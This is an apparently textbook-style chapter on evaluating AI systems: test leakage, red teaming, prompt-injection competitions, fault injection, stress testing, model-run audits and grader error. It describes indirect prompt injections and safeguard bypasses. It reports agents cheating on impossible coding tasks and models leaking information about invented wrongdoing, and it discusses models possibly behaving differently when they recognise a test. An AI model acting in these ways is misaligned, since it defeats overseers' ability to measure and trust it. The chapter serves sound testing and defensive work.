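Suppose 200 of 1,000 test cases have leaked into the training data, and the system gets 99% of those right but only 80% of the others. Its overall score is 83.8%, which falls to 80% when the leaked cases are removed. The lower figure is the better forecast if the remaining cases still match the operational profile. If most of the leaked cases came from one stratum, the testers must reweight the remaining cases to match that profile. An audit that finds no signs of leakage is weaker evidence than one that finds some, because a model trained on paraphrases of the test may leave no verbatim trace.

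Bringing the model to the data is a safer way to prevent leakage. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened a service that does this, Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), which it describes as a "sequestered testbed" (NIST, 2026). Data providers submit a task and an original data set that nobody else can reach. Model providers submit models, and NIST tests them all on the same hidden data with the same metrics. AITE began with three tests and results from one model. The tests involve image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to the American National Standards Institute's notice *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026). AITE measures models rather than complete systems with their users, so a good result is still developmental evidence.

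### Composing an evaluation from its purpose

Testers have to combine these choices into one evaluation. The TEVV-Athlon draft (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation) is a general procedure for doing so. According to NIST, an evaluation in this framework consists of "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on "Blocks" related to the concepts the evaluators want to measure.

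According to *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026), the draft also warns about Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure can stop being a good one once it becomes a target. It recommends several complementary kinds of evaluation, including real-world tests.

Marks, a consultant on risk and compliance, gives the names of the framework's four stages. The shop might apply them to its refund agent like this:

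1. Articulate and organise. The shop states the decision it faces, which is whether to let the agent pay claims of up to $200 without review, and what it would need to know to make that decision.
2. Define and construct. It chooses its measures, such as the rates of wrongful payments and wrongful refusals. It then draws a withheld set from recent claims, with extra cases for altered receipts and other rare conditions.
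3. Apply and measure. It runs every case several times on the exact configuration that it plans to release, and records the results for each stratum.
4. Synthesise and interrogate. It reweights the results by last year's claims and asks which conclusions they support. If the set contained few messages in Spanish, the shop might release the agent in English only, or go back and collect more cases.

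The public comment period on the draft closed on 6 October 2026. Because the framework is flexible, two vendors who each compose their own evaluation may produce results that buyers cannot compare. Marks advises buyers to ask whether a vendor's results are evidence about the buyer's own intended use. A shop choosing between two refund agents could check this by running both on the same refund claims that neither vendor has seen.

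## Red teaming with human testers

In red teaming, people try to make the system fail and can change tactics after each answer. They sometimes find failures that nobody had listed, while random samples and combinatorial tests cover only conditions that someone thought to list. Software can make far more attempts, but a person may notice that an odd answer matters even when no rule flags it.

Red teaming comes from military planning and then computer security, where a red team plays the attacker so that defenders can find their weak points first. AI developers adopted the name but only part of the procedure. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) draw on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about computer-security red teams. Every AI team had attacked a model, but none reported agreeing terms with the host organisation beforehand or scanning the surrounding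 software for weaknesses. None of the computer-security teams had attacked an AI component. Sinha and colleagues want the two kinds of team to merge because real attackers use the easiest way in. Microsoft's red team also attacks complete systems, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025).

### Setting the objective and the rules

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) suggests starting each area of testing with a question: "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" For the refund agent, the question might be whether a customer with an ordinary account can get it to pay a claim the shop doesn't owe. This specifies the attacker, the attacker's access and the harm, so testers know what would count as success.

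An open brief suits a new kind of system, whose failures are hard to guess. Red teamers who tried the speech feature of OpenAI's GPT-4o found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice, a failure few people would have listed in advance. Whoever writes the brief also decides whose harm counts. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), which draws on 26 interviews and observation of three public events, examines who gets to define problematic behaviour.

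Computer-security teams set the terms of a test in a document called the rules of engagement. It covers the scope, the kind of attacker to imitate, prohibited actions and the timetable for disclosing findings. The shop's rules might require dummy accounts, forbid real payments and name someone to call if a tester reaches live customer records. The rules should also protect the testers. According to Sinha and colleagues, the usage policies of leading AI providers often give no legal protection to researchers acting in good faith.

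The host also has to decide whether to warn its own security staff. A surprise exercise tests whether they notice an attack, but someone in authority must know about the exercise and be able to stop it.

### Choosing testers, access and time

Domain experts can spot a dangerous answer that looks reasonable to other testers. For example, OpenAI had scientists examine how well its o1 models could develop biological experiments. Security specialists know how to combine a weakness in the model with one in the software around it. Ordinary users run into failures without trying to attack the system, and they know how people in their position talk.

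People without technical training can sometimes break a chatbot. A tester with a humanities doctorate, writing in *Red Teaming 2*, was struck that developers now had to worry about people with that background.

Professional testers often try to stand in for users, with mixed results. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it. Few had used research on users to decide which harms to look for, and they answered vaguely when asked whom they were protecting. One company, however, recruited especially aggressive users and placed them among its professional testers. For the refund agent, a sensible team might include a retail fraud investigator, a security specialist and several customers who speak the shop's main languages.

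Testers also need access to the right version of the system. Ahmad and colleagues compare four possibilities:

| Version | What it can show | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Before release, no safeguards | What the model can do if every safeguard fails | Hard to use and unlike the finished product |
| Before release, some safeguards | Whether the model refuses what it should | Still unlike the finished product |
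| Before release, safeguards in the model and the system | Whether the safeguards work together | May lack the monitoring and enforcement of the live service |
| After release | How the live service stands up to attack | Users are already exposed |

An operational test needs one of the last two. Testers can make many more attempts if their own programs have direct access to the system, but testing through the ordinary customer interface better shows what a customer could do.

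Ren and colleagues found that red teaming often takes place after a product is finished and just before its release, when it is too late to change the design in response to the findings. A short early round on a prototype of the refund agent could show that the agent should never control the payment limit. A longer round on the release version could then test that limit.

### Turning attempts into findings

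Testers should log every attempt, failed or successful, because both kinds are needed to calculate a success rate. The log should include the exact configuration, the whole conversation and every tool call. For each finding, OpenAI also asks its testers for the type of risk, a severity grade and the reasons for that grade. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, wanted to reanalyse published attack experiments but had to run their own, because the existing records were not detailed enough.

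People other than the attackers should grade the attempts, as in NIST's *ARIA Red Teamer Orientation*. Grading errors distort the results most when successes are rare. Suppose that 1% of attempts succeed, and that a grader recognises 90% of those but wrongly marks 2% of the failed attempts as successes. The grader will report a success rate of 0.01 × 90% + 0.99 × 2% = 2.88%, nearly three times the true rate, and more than two-thirds of the reported successes will be false. A second grader should therefore check the reported successes before anyone acts on them.

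The same grader can also make two equally vulnerable systems look different. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, half of the attacks on each system succeed, and the grader is 80% accurate on both. But the grader misses more successes on one system and counts more failed attacks as successes on the other, so the measured success rates are 46% and 60%.

The team then removes duplicates. Software can delete exact copies, but a person usually has to decide whether two different messages exploit the same weakness. If five wordings all exploit the same missing payment check, the team has found one failure mode with five examples. The number of examples is still worth recording because it gives some idea of how easy the weakness is to find.

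The team then ranks the failure modes by severity and by how likely someone is to exploit them, regardless of how ingenious the attack was. For example, a crude message that gets the system to make a $50,000 payment ranks above a clever one that only gets a rude reply.

A finding is useful to developers only if they can reproduce it. Testers should report the configuration, the steps, the behaviour they expected and how many repeat runs failed, such as seven out of 20. A developer who tries to reproduce an intermittent failure only once may see nothing and close the report. Until the failure is fixed, only people who need the steps should have them.

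A weakness that testers find in one developer's model may also exist in other developers' models, so the rules of engagement should specify who tells those developers. Sinha and colleagues describe a case in which researchers told OpenAI about a method of extracting training data. OpenAI fixed the vulnerability, but Google later released models that had it too.

### The exercise at CAMLIS

In October 2024 the nonprofit Humane Intelligence and a US government partner ran a public red-teaming exercise at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning in information security. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak et al., 2025) reports that 457 people enrolled in the exercise's online qualifier, part of NIST's ARIA pilot, and that the organisers chose the red team from the 30 highest scorers. These testers worked in two teams and attacked products from four companies that had applied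 to take part. They tried to produce failures in six risk categories from NIST's guidance on generative AI, and judged whether the categories were useful for red teaming.

The results are known mainly through the press. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, the products were Meta's Llama model, the modelling platform Anote, Synthesia's avatar generator and a security system from Robust Intelligence. The testers found 139 new ways around the safeguards. Some safeguards failed in languages other than English, some products disclosed personal data, and some of NIST's categories were too vague to use. The Decoder puts attendance at about 40 rather than 30. The article doesn't give the number of attempts, so the 139 findings show that strong testers could find many ways around the safeguards in two days, but not how often any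 of them worked.

The testers wrote a report, but it was never published. In *unofficial publication* (2025), one of them notes that this was in January 2025 and leaves readers to draw their own conclusions. According to The Decoder's summary of a *Wired* investigation, several people familiar with the matter said that officials wanted to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. One participant suspected hostility to work on diversity. However, a former NIST employee said that publishing such studies had already been very difficult under President Biden, so the change of government may not be the whole explanation. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment.

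Company representatives attended the exercise and could take the findings home. Businesses that had built products on the same models had no such opportunity.

### The Singapore exercises

Humane Intelligence ran a related exercise in late 2024 with a Singaporean regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), to look for cultural stereotypes in four language models. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* reports that 54 experts from nine countries, in fields such as linguistics and sociology, took part, along with more than 300 people online. Unusually for red teaming, the organisers told the testers to write as ordinary, well-meaning users.

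Before the event, experts from each country agreed on which stereotypes mattered most there. The scoring rewarded testers for covering several kinds of bias, exploring each in depth and not repeating themselves. It also encouraged them to get a biased answer with a single message, because single messages are easier to turn into a benchmark. Annotators followed a written guide to what counted as harmful and how to treat borderline cases.

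The half-day challenge produced 1,335 successes, 86.1% of them from a single message and 69.4% in regional languages rather than English. The first percentage partly reflects the scoring. The second is a share of successes, so models that were equally biased in every language would produce the same result if testers made 69.4% of their attempts in regional languages. IMDA calls the findings indicative and acknowledges that the testers' command of each language affected them. The exercise did establish that these models could produce stereotypes without an attacker, which a test with hostile users could not have shown.

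A second edition in January 2026 made grading much simpler. The organisers hid a secret code in each of seven simulated applications, and testers scored by getting the application to reveal it. More than 80 testers from 14 countries had three hours to attack the applications in English and in a regional language, according to IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026). The rules banned brute force, attacks meant to overload the system, and collaboration. Every tester solved at least one challenge in each language, but only six solved all of them.

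This time IMDA divided successes by attempts. For one of four groups of techniques, the success rate was 22% in English and 53% in regional languages. For another group, which relied on social and cultural framing, it was 38% in English and 26% in regional languages. The first person to solve a challenge earned the most points, so testers had an incentive to use the quickest method rather than look for a second one.

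### A competition to hijack agents

Much larger competitions have tested agents. In one, the security company Gray Swan offered $40,000 in prizes for indirect prompt injections, which are hostile instructions placed in an email, web page or file that an agent will read. The fraudulent receipt in the refund agent's failure analysis is an example. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report the results in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*

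Over three weeks, 464 people attacked 13 models in 41 simulated tasks. In most tasks, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a specified harmful action and then gave the user no sign of it. Software checked the action, and a language model graded the agent's final message. Excluding exact duplicates, testers made 271,588 attempts and submitted 67,634 of them for judging, of which 8,648 succeeded.

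Every model failed at least once. The success rate of attempts ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main rounds, testers succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 tasks and against Gemini in all 37. In an earlier competition, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times.

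The count of successful attacks overstates their variety. Dziemian and colleagues later found 63 nearly identical attacks, all from one participant. Together they worked in 21 tasks and on nine models. Deleting exact copies had not removed any of the 63 from the count. A developer would do better to treat them as one serious weakness.

Several companies whose models were being tested, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta, helped design the tasks. The organisers hid the models' names from the testers. This should have prevented favouritism during the attacks, but it could not remove any bias in the choice of tasks.

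### What an attack success rate means

One confirmed successful attack proves that the system can fail in the configuration that the testers attacked. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red teaming an "existence proof". Such a proof can refute a claim like "the agent cannot pay more than $200". Finding no failures does not prove that the system is sound, because the testers may have been too few, too hurried or too unskilled.

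The attack success rate is harder to interpret because it depends on how the organisers count. Gray Swan's competition had a success rate of 3.2% per attempt but 12.8% per submission, since testers mostly submitted attacks that looked promising.

An attack's measured success rate also depends on how many tries the attacker gets. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance (1 − 0.99³⁹²) of working at least once in 392 independent tries. Chouldechova and colleagues found a study that gave one attack method 392 tries per request and a rival method only one. The study reported success rates of 89% and 31%, but these can't show which method was better because the number of tries differed.

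The choice of attacks matters just as much. After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 attacks that had succeeded against at least one model. Of these, 45% worked against Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 8.5% of the attempts against it during the competition. The replay left out the attacks that had never worked, which raised the success rate.

Success rates also depend on the testers' skill and knowledge. A few skilled people disproportionately influenced the competition's results. Contestants could see the agent's conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause, information that real attackers often lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single-turn attack, but an attacker more skilled than the average contestant could exceed them.

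None of these rates estimates how often the system will fail in ordinary use, because that also depends on how often people attack it. Suppose the refund agent reads 2,000 receipts a day, one in 1,000 contains hostile instructions, and 0.5% of those succeed. The shop should then expect 2,000 × 0.001 × 0.005 = 0.01 successful attacks a day, or one every 100 days. But a fraudster who finds a receipt that works will send it again, and perhaps sell it, so last month's frequency is a poor guide to next month's.

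Attack success rates are more useful for comparisons, as long as the testers have the same skill, time and access, and the attacks are graded the same way. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, says the sharp differences between models can help people choose one. To compare a system before and after a repair, testers should replay the old attacks and also try to invent new ones. Dziemian and colleagues note that attackers who adapted their methods have easily beaten defences that had stopped every attack in a test.

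### Red teaming without consequences

Critics say that red teaming can be done for show. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, accept that it can be valuable, but argue that presenting it as a remedy for every risk comes close to "security theater". *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) calls it "merely a performative exercise" unless the organisation then tracks and ranks the findings, makes repairs and checks that the repairs cause no new problems.

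Ren and colleagues' interviews suggest how this happens inside companies. One tester said managers had ordered the team to stop its attacks because they wanted the defenders to win. Another described a team that worked through an assigned list of keywords and discussed nothing else. A company could do either and still truthfully say it had red-teamed its product. These are individual accounts from a small sample, so they can't show how common such practices are.

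One reply is to make the follow-up binding before testing starts. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that the specification for the exercise include repair deadlines based on severity, retests, and criteria for deciding whether a finding reveals a wider problem. The shop might agree that a catastrophic finding blocks the release, and that a critical one allows two weeks for a repair and a retest by the person who found it. If the shop misses the deadline, the agent loses its power to pay. These terms aren't binding if the same manager can waive them under pressure, and *AI Security Priorities* concedes that enforcement still depends on company policy or regulation.

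Some weaknesses have no known fix. Sinha and colleagues point out that researchers have spent over a decade studying images designed to fool classifiers, with little progress on preventing such attacks. A deadline for a perfect fix would be pointless in such cases. The rule should instead let the developer limit the damage, for example with a payment cap that the agent cannot change. It should also require testers to attack the cap.

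If each severe finding can delay a release, binding rules also give the developer a reason to limit what testers find by setting a narrow brief and choosing inexperienced testers. The developer should therefore not set the scope alone, and the rules should let testers publish after a fixed period for repairs, as Sinha and colleagues recommend.

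## Automated search for failures

Software can try thousands of inputs overnight, but it finds only failures that its search can reach and its grader can detect. Testers use four main methods. Perturbation tests alter the input, fault injection breaks something the system depends on, adaptive stress testing steers a simulator towards a failure, and automated auditing has one model converse with another.

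Pan and colleagues treat altered queries and injected errors as forms of accelerated testing, in which engineers stress a product, for example by heating it, to make it fail sooner. The failure rate under extra stress differs from the rate in ordinary use.

### Perturbation tests

A perturbation test needs a set of cases and a list of changes that should leave the right answer alone. For a chatbot these might be synonyms, spelling mistakes or a new order of facts, and for a camera, darkness or rain. Badagi and colleagues describe language models as highly sensitive to phrasing, order and framing, so even trivial changes are worth trying. The shop might test its refund agent like this:

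1. Take 200 past claims and run each one twice without changing it.
2. Have software write several new versions of each claim, and have a person check a sample to confirm that the right decision is still the same.
3. Run the new versions and compare the decisions with the originals.
4. Report the share of decisions that changed, separately for each kind of change, along with the pairs of messages.

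The unchanged runs provide a baseline for the model's randomness. If 4% of decisions differ between two identical runs and 11% differ after rewording, the rewording accounts for only about 7 of the 11 percentage points.

Some changes to an input look harmless but alter the right answer. If software rewrites "4 March" as "04/03", an American reader will take it for 3 April, and an expired claim may then appear to be within the refund period. If the system changes its decision on that claim, that would not be a failure.

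The method also works on claims that nobody has labelled, since two different decisions on the same claim can't both be right. But it detects only inconsistency, so an agent that refuses every valid claim above $100, however the customer words it, passes.

### Fault injection

According to *ReliabilityBench* (2026), chaos engineering, the practice of deliberately causing faults in live systems to see whether they cope, began with Netflix's Simian Army. An agent that can move money, however, is better tested on dummy accounts. Testers need a working agent, a set of tasks and a list of faults. They place a small program between the agent and its tools. The program normally passes messages through, but it can delay, drop or alter them. Testers run each task with and without the faults and compare the results.

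For the refund agent, the program could let a payment go through but withhold the confirmation. The tester then checks the payment records to see whether the agent paid the customer twice. The tester can't rely on the agent's closing message, because it may report a single payment in either case.

In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) injected faults into the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They based the mix of faults on 57,240 discussions of bugs and code changes from 1,774 public tool projects. The faults included error messages, delays, hangs and wrong data. Two open-weight models, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, attempted 25 tasks in three agent frameworks, for 1,350 runs in total. With these faults, the average task score fell from 8.08 out of 10 to 3.23. The larger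 model kept no greater share of its normal score than the smaller one.

That fall is hard to interpret as a failure rate. About 91% of the injected faults were permanent, partly because people report persistent bugs more often than passing ones, and an agent can't finish a task if the only suitable tool never works. The best it can do then is admit this, so testers should grade its honesty separately from its task score. The agent gave a plausible answer without proper evidence from its tools in 27 of the 450 runs with faults, and in 21 of the 450 baseline runs, in which the program passed every message through unchanged. Without that baseline, testers could have attributed all 27 answers to the faults.

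AgentChaos, which Tan, Sun and colleagues presented in an August 2026 paper, injects faults into the replies that an agent receives from its language model rather than its tools. The faults are errors, timeouts, empty replies, replies cut to 30% of their length, garbled characters and replies in the wrong format. Each can affect either the text of a reply or the tool call in it, and can occur once, on every call, on 30% of calls or on the first three calls. These options give 48 settings (6 × 2 × 4). The developers add eight compound faults and nine that occur at a chosen step, for 65 in all.

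They tested five agent systems with four models on seven benchmarks, and measured how many percentage points the success rate lost, averaged across faults. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, four of the systems lost this much:

| Model | MapCoder (fixed sequence of steps) | MAD (debate between agents) | AutoGen (conversation between agents) | EvoMAC (repeated revision) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
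| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.6 | 24.2 | 19.4 | 18.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 49.3 | 18.3 | 21.4 | 23.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 46.5 | 17.7 | 15.4 | 19.9 |
| Seed-1.8 | 46.8 | 19.1 | 20.0 | 20.6 |

MapCoder is the most fragile system by a wide margin with all four models, but the order of the other three changes from model to model. These figures only partly support the developers' conclusion that architecture rather than the model determines robustness, and that the systems rank the same whichever model they use. A fifth system, Mini-SE, lost only 0.87 points, but it was tested on a different benchmark, so it may not be more robust than the rest.

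Agents have more trouble with faults that look like normal output than with obvious errors. They usually notice a server error and try again, whereas a truncated reply can pass from step to step as if it were complete. Truncation did the most damage in the AgentChaos tests, and existing diagnostic methods identified it correctly only 4.3% of the time. *AgentCheck* (2026) found a similar pattern with tools. Five agent set-ups passed 92% of tests in which a tool failed to run properly, but only about 48% of those in which it returned bad data. Testers with little time should therefore start with plausible wrong data, such as last year's refund policy, rather than with crashes.

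Fault injection tests only the faults on the list. An average across 65 settings also weights rare and common faults equally, so the shop would need records of how often its own tools fail before it could use the result to forecast anything.

### Adaptive stress testing

Random simulation is an expensive way to find rare accidents, because nearly every run ends safely. Adaptive stress testing treats the search as an optimisation problem. The testers supply a simulator containing the system, a definition of failure, and a model of how likely each disturbance is, such as a pedestrian speeding up or a sensor misreading a distance. A search program then chooses the disturbances. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the objective as:

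maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, sₜ, aₜ) subject to sₜ ∈ E

Here s is the state of the simulated world at each step, a is the disturbance at that step, and E is the set of failures, such as collisions. The program searches for the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure.

For example, a simulated car may meet three disturbances as it approaches a crossing. In one collision, the pedestrian hesitates, the sensor slightly misjudges the distance and the pedestrian then hurries. Each step has a probability of 0.1, so the whole path has a probability of 0.1³, or 0.001. In another collision, two ordinary steps with a probability of 0.8 each precede a sudden sprint with a probability of 0.0001, so the whole path has a probability of 0.000064. The first path ranks higher because it is about 16 times as likely, even though the second looks more dramatic.

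The search usually works by reinforcement learning:

1. The program resets the simulator and chooses a disturbance.
2. The simulator moves forward one step, and the car responds.
3. The program receives a higher score for likelier disturbances and a large penalty if the run ends without a failure.
4. It repeats this many times and learns to choose disturbances that score well.

If every safe run received the same penalty, the program would have little guidance until it found its first crash. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) describes an optional term that distinguishes between safe runs. For a car, this could be the smallest gap between the car and the pedestrian, so that a near miss scores better than a run in which they never come close. The program doesn't need access to the inner workings of the simulator or the car. *Adaptive Stress Testing*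 (2018) treats the simulator as a black box.

Detailed simulators are slow, which limits how many runs a search can make. In *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021) therefore searched a fast, crude simulator first. They then used each failure as a demonstration for a second search, which adapted the disturbances until the failure also occurred in a detailed simulator. They also ran adaptive stress testing on DriveSim, NVIDIA's detailed driving simulator, as a proof of concept.

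The search produces a list of disturbances that anyone can replay, with an estimated probability. The accuracy of that estimate depends on the disturbance model. If the testers underestimate how often pedestrians run, the search will rank accidents involving running pedestrians too low. It may also return many versions of one accident or, unless the definition of failure excludes them, collisions in which a pedestrian walks into a stationary car. If the search finds no failures, the car may be safe, or the search may have stopped too soon.

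### Automated auditing by models

In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool in which one model tests another. A person describes a situation in ordinary language, for example an agent that comes across signs of fraud while summarising documents. An auditor model plans the test, plays the user, and invents the tools and their results. It can go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A judge model then scores the transcript for behaviours such as deception and flattery, and people read the most worrying transcripts.

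Anthropic's pilot covered 111 scenarios and 14 models. In some scenarios, models leaked information about wrongdoing inside an invented company, sometimes even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suggests that the models may have been following a familiar story pattern rather than responding to any harm. The transcripts therefore provide real information about the models, but may not show how they would act in a real office.

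Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) expanded the set to 181 scenarios. Two auditor models ran each scenario, producing 362 transcripts per tested model, and three judges from different developers scored every transcript. Anthropic warns that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because their absolute size depends on the largely arbitrary number of scenarios that give a model the chance to misbehave.

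*How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* used Petri to look for breaches of published rules. The researchers divided Anthropic's rules for its Claude models into 205 testable statements, tested seven models against them, and checked the flagged transcripts against the rules before counting a violation. Claude Sonnet 4 had a confirmed violation rate of 15.0%, or about 30 violations, and the later Sonnet 4.6 had 2.0%, or about four. The researchers could not tell whether the newer model behaved better or had become better at noticing tests. They also used a second search method to catch simple, single-exchange failures that Petri had missed.

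Audit results depend heavily on what information the auditor is given. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, used Petri to look for agents that cheat on impossible programming tasks, and scored the cheating from 1 to 10. When they gave the auditor a real software project, the average score for one pair of auditor and tested model fell from 4.8 to 1.3. When they instead gave it records of the tested model's earlier attempts at similar tasks, the average score for one pair rose from 1.7 to 6.1. Most of that rise came from a short description of the earlier benchmark, probably because it suggested ways to provoke cheating. A developer who changes the auditor between two versions of a product therefore can't tell whether the product has improved.

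Researchers can measure what auditors miss by planting failures for them to find. Anthropic's AuditBench contains 56 models, each trained to show one of 14 hidden behaviours. Tools that produced accurate evidence when researchers tested them in isolation often failed to help an auditing agent, which might underuse them or draw the wrong conclusion from their results.

### Grouping the failures and finding the boundary

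An automated search may return thousands of failures with only a few causes. To group them, testers can record each failure's conditions, the first step that went wrong and the resulting harm, then have software put similar records together. For conversations, software can convert each transcript into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers, and look for clusters. These clusters often follow the topic rather than the cause. For example, ten conversations about shoes in which the system wrongly refused a request may form one cluster, even though five refusals came from an old policy and five from misread dates.

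A person should therefore read several cases from each cluster, guess at the cause and test the guess. If the cause is an old policy document, removing it should make the failures stop, while changing the product from shoes to shirts should make no difference. It also helps to remove details from each case one at a time, putting back any detail whose removal makes the failure disappear. The details that remain are a good description of the failure mode.

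Testers also want to know where performance begins to fall. In this invented example, a car's camera system tries to detect a pedestrian at four distances and in three densities of fog. Each cell gives the number of detections in 20 runs:

| Visibility in fog | Pedestrian at 20 m | 40 m | 60 m | 80 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 20 | 20 | 20 | 19 |
| 100 m | 20 | 19 | 14 | 6 |
| 50 m | 19 | 11 | 2 | 0 |

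If the testers had varied one condition at a time, starting from a near pedestrian in light fog, they would have tested only the cells in the top row and the first column. The system detected the pedestrian at least 19 times out of 20 in each of those cells. The failures appear only when the fog is thicker and the pedestrian is also farther away.

Suppose the minimum is 19 detections out of 20, which is far too lax for a real car but keeps the example small. The boundary lies at 80 m or more in light fog, between 40 m and 60 m in medium fog, and between 20 m and 40 m in thick fog. The testers should next halve the gaps by trying 50 m in medium fog and 30 m in thick fog, and repeat this until the boundary is precise enough. More runs at 80 m in thick fog would add little, since the system plainly fails there. A full grid becomes too large when there are many conditions, so testers fit a statistical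 model to the results and run the next tests where its predictions of whether the system will pass are least certain.

Engineers can then use the boundary to set the operating envelope. A car that takes half a second to react and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 23 m to stop from 50 km/h, but only about 16 m from 40 km/h. If it reliably detects pedestrians only within 20 m in thick fog, it should be limited to 40 km/h in those conditions or kept from driving in them.

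### When the simulator is wrong

A failure found in a simulator may not occur in the real system, so testers try to reproduce it there. For a car, they might replay the scenario on a test track with a soft dummy. For the refund agent, they run the same messages through the release version with real software and test accounts. If the failure doesn't recur after several attempts, the simulator may have caused it.

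Simulators can also miss failures. If the simulated cameras never get dirty, no number of runs will reveal that mud on the lens blinds the car. Testers therefore need to replay some simulated successes on the track, as well as failures. Suppose 200 of 10,000 simulated runs fail, and the testers replay 40 of the failures and 50 of the successes, chosen at random. If 30 of the 40 failures recur and the car fails in one of the 50 successes, the testers would estimate that about 150 of the 200 simulated failures are real and that about 2% of the 9,800 successes, or 196, are missed failures. One failure in 50 is a very rough basis for the second estimate, but it is enough to show that the simulator might miss more failures than it finds.

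Automated auditing relies on simulated users and tools, which can be unrealistic. The simulated patients in Bean and colleagues' medical study did better than real people, and a simulated office can be unconvincing in other ways. Models that recognise a test may behave differently in it, a problem known as evaluation awareness. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) measured realism by showing a judge an audit transcript alongside a real one and recording how often it mistook the audit for the real transcript. Giving the auditor real system prompts, tool descriptions and code raised that rate from 4.6% to 32.8%.

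In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026), the auditor continued real programming sessions instead of inventing new ones. The judge preferred these audits to real sessions 42% of the time, compared with 29% for invented scenarios and 43% for the original sessions. In 900 audits, no model said it was in a test, and five were unsure. These counts include only suspicions the models stated.

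Realism can also make results harder to interpret. When Anthropic made Petri's scenarios more natural, it hid the opportunities to misbehave among routine material, and some models never detected them. A lower rate of misconduct may then reflect undetected opportunities rather than better behavior.

### When the grader is wrong

Searches on this scale depend on automated graders. When a failure leaves a definite trace, such as a duplicate payment in the records, ordinary software can grade it reliably. A language model usually grades honesty or helpfulness, and testers have to measure its error rate by comparing its grades with people's.

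*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) compared a model judge with two people on 60 test cases. The judge agreed with one person on 80.0% of the cases and with the other on 73.3%. These figures sound respectable, but most of the agreement could have been luck. If both graders pass most cases, they will often agree even if they choose at random. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

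Kappa is 0 when two graders agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. The judge's kappa with the second person was only 0.149, which implies that chance would have produced agreement on about 69% of cases. The two people agreed with each other on 83.3% of cases, with a kappa of 0.359, so no judge could have matched both of them on every case. This much disagreement may also mean that the definition of failure was vague.

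Adding more judges helps less than it might seem to. The three judges in Slater and colleagues' study agreed moderately well on how badly the tested models had behaved, but judges, like duplicate checking agents, may share mistakes. People should check a random sample of cases without seeing the judge's verdicts. The sample should include some cases that the judge passed, because checking only the flagged cases reveals false alarms but not missed failures.

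Testers can use the measured errors to correct the failure rate. They subtract the false-alarm rate from both the reported rate and the share of real failures that the grader catches, then divide the first result by the second. For the grader in the earlier red-teaming example, this gives (2.88% − 2%) ÷ (90% − 2%) = 1%, the true rate.

This correction works poorly when failures are rare. If the human reviewers had estimated the false-alarm rate at 2.5% instead of 2%, the corrected figure would have been 0.43%, less than half the true rate. People should then read every flagged transcript, plus a random sample of the rest to estimate how many failures the judge missed.

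## Replaying real use before release

Automated searches generate most of their inputs, so they can't show how often users will encounter the failures they find. Developers who already have a system in service can instead test a new version on real inputs. In replay, the new version answers recorded conversations. In shadow mode, it processes live inputs as they arrive, and the developers record its outputs without acting on them. Users never see the new version's mistakes with either method. A random sample of the inputs has the same mix as real use, so developers don't need to reweight the failure rate.

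### The five steps of deployment simulation

OpenAI calls its form of replay deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe it in five steps:

1. Sample conversation openings. The developers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep everything up to and including the chosen message, after software has removed identifying details.
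2. Regenerate the next reply. The new model answers each message in an environment as close as possible to the live service.
3. Audit the replies. An automated search looks for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Freeze the graders and forecast. The developers add any new kinds to their list and fix the instructions for the model that grades each kind. If the grader flags 20 of 100,000 replies, the forecast is 20 per 100,000.
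5. Check the forecast. After release, the same graders label real conversations with the new model.

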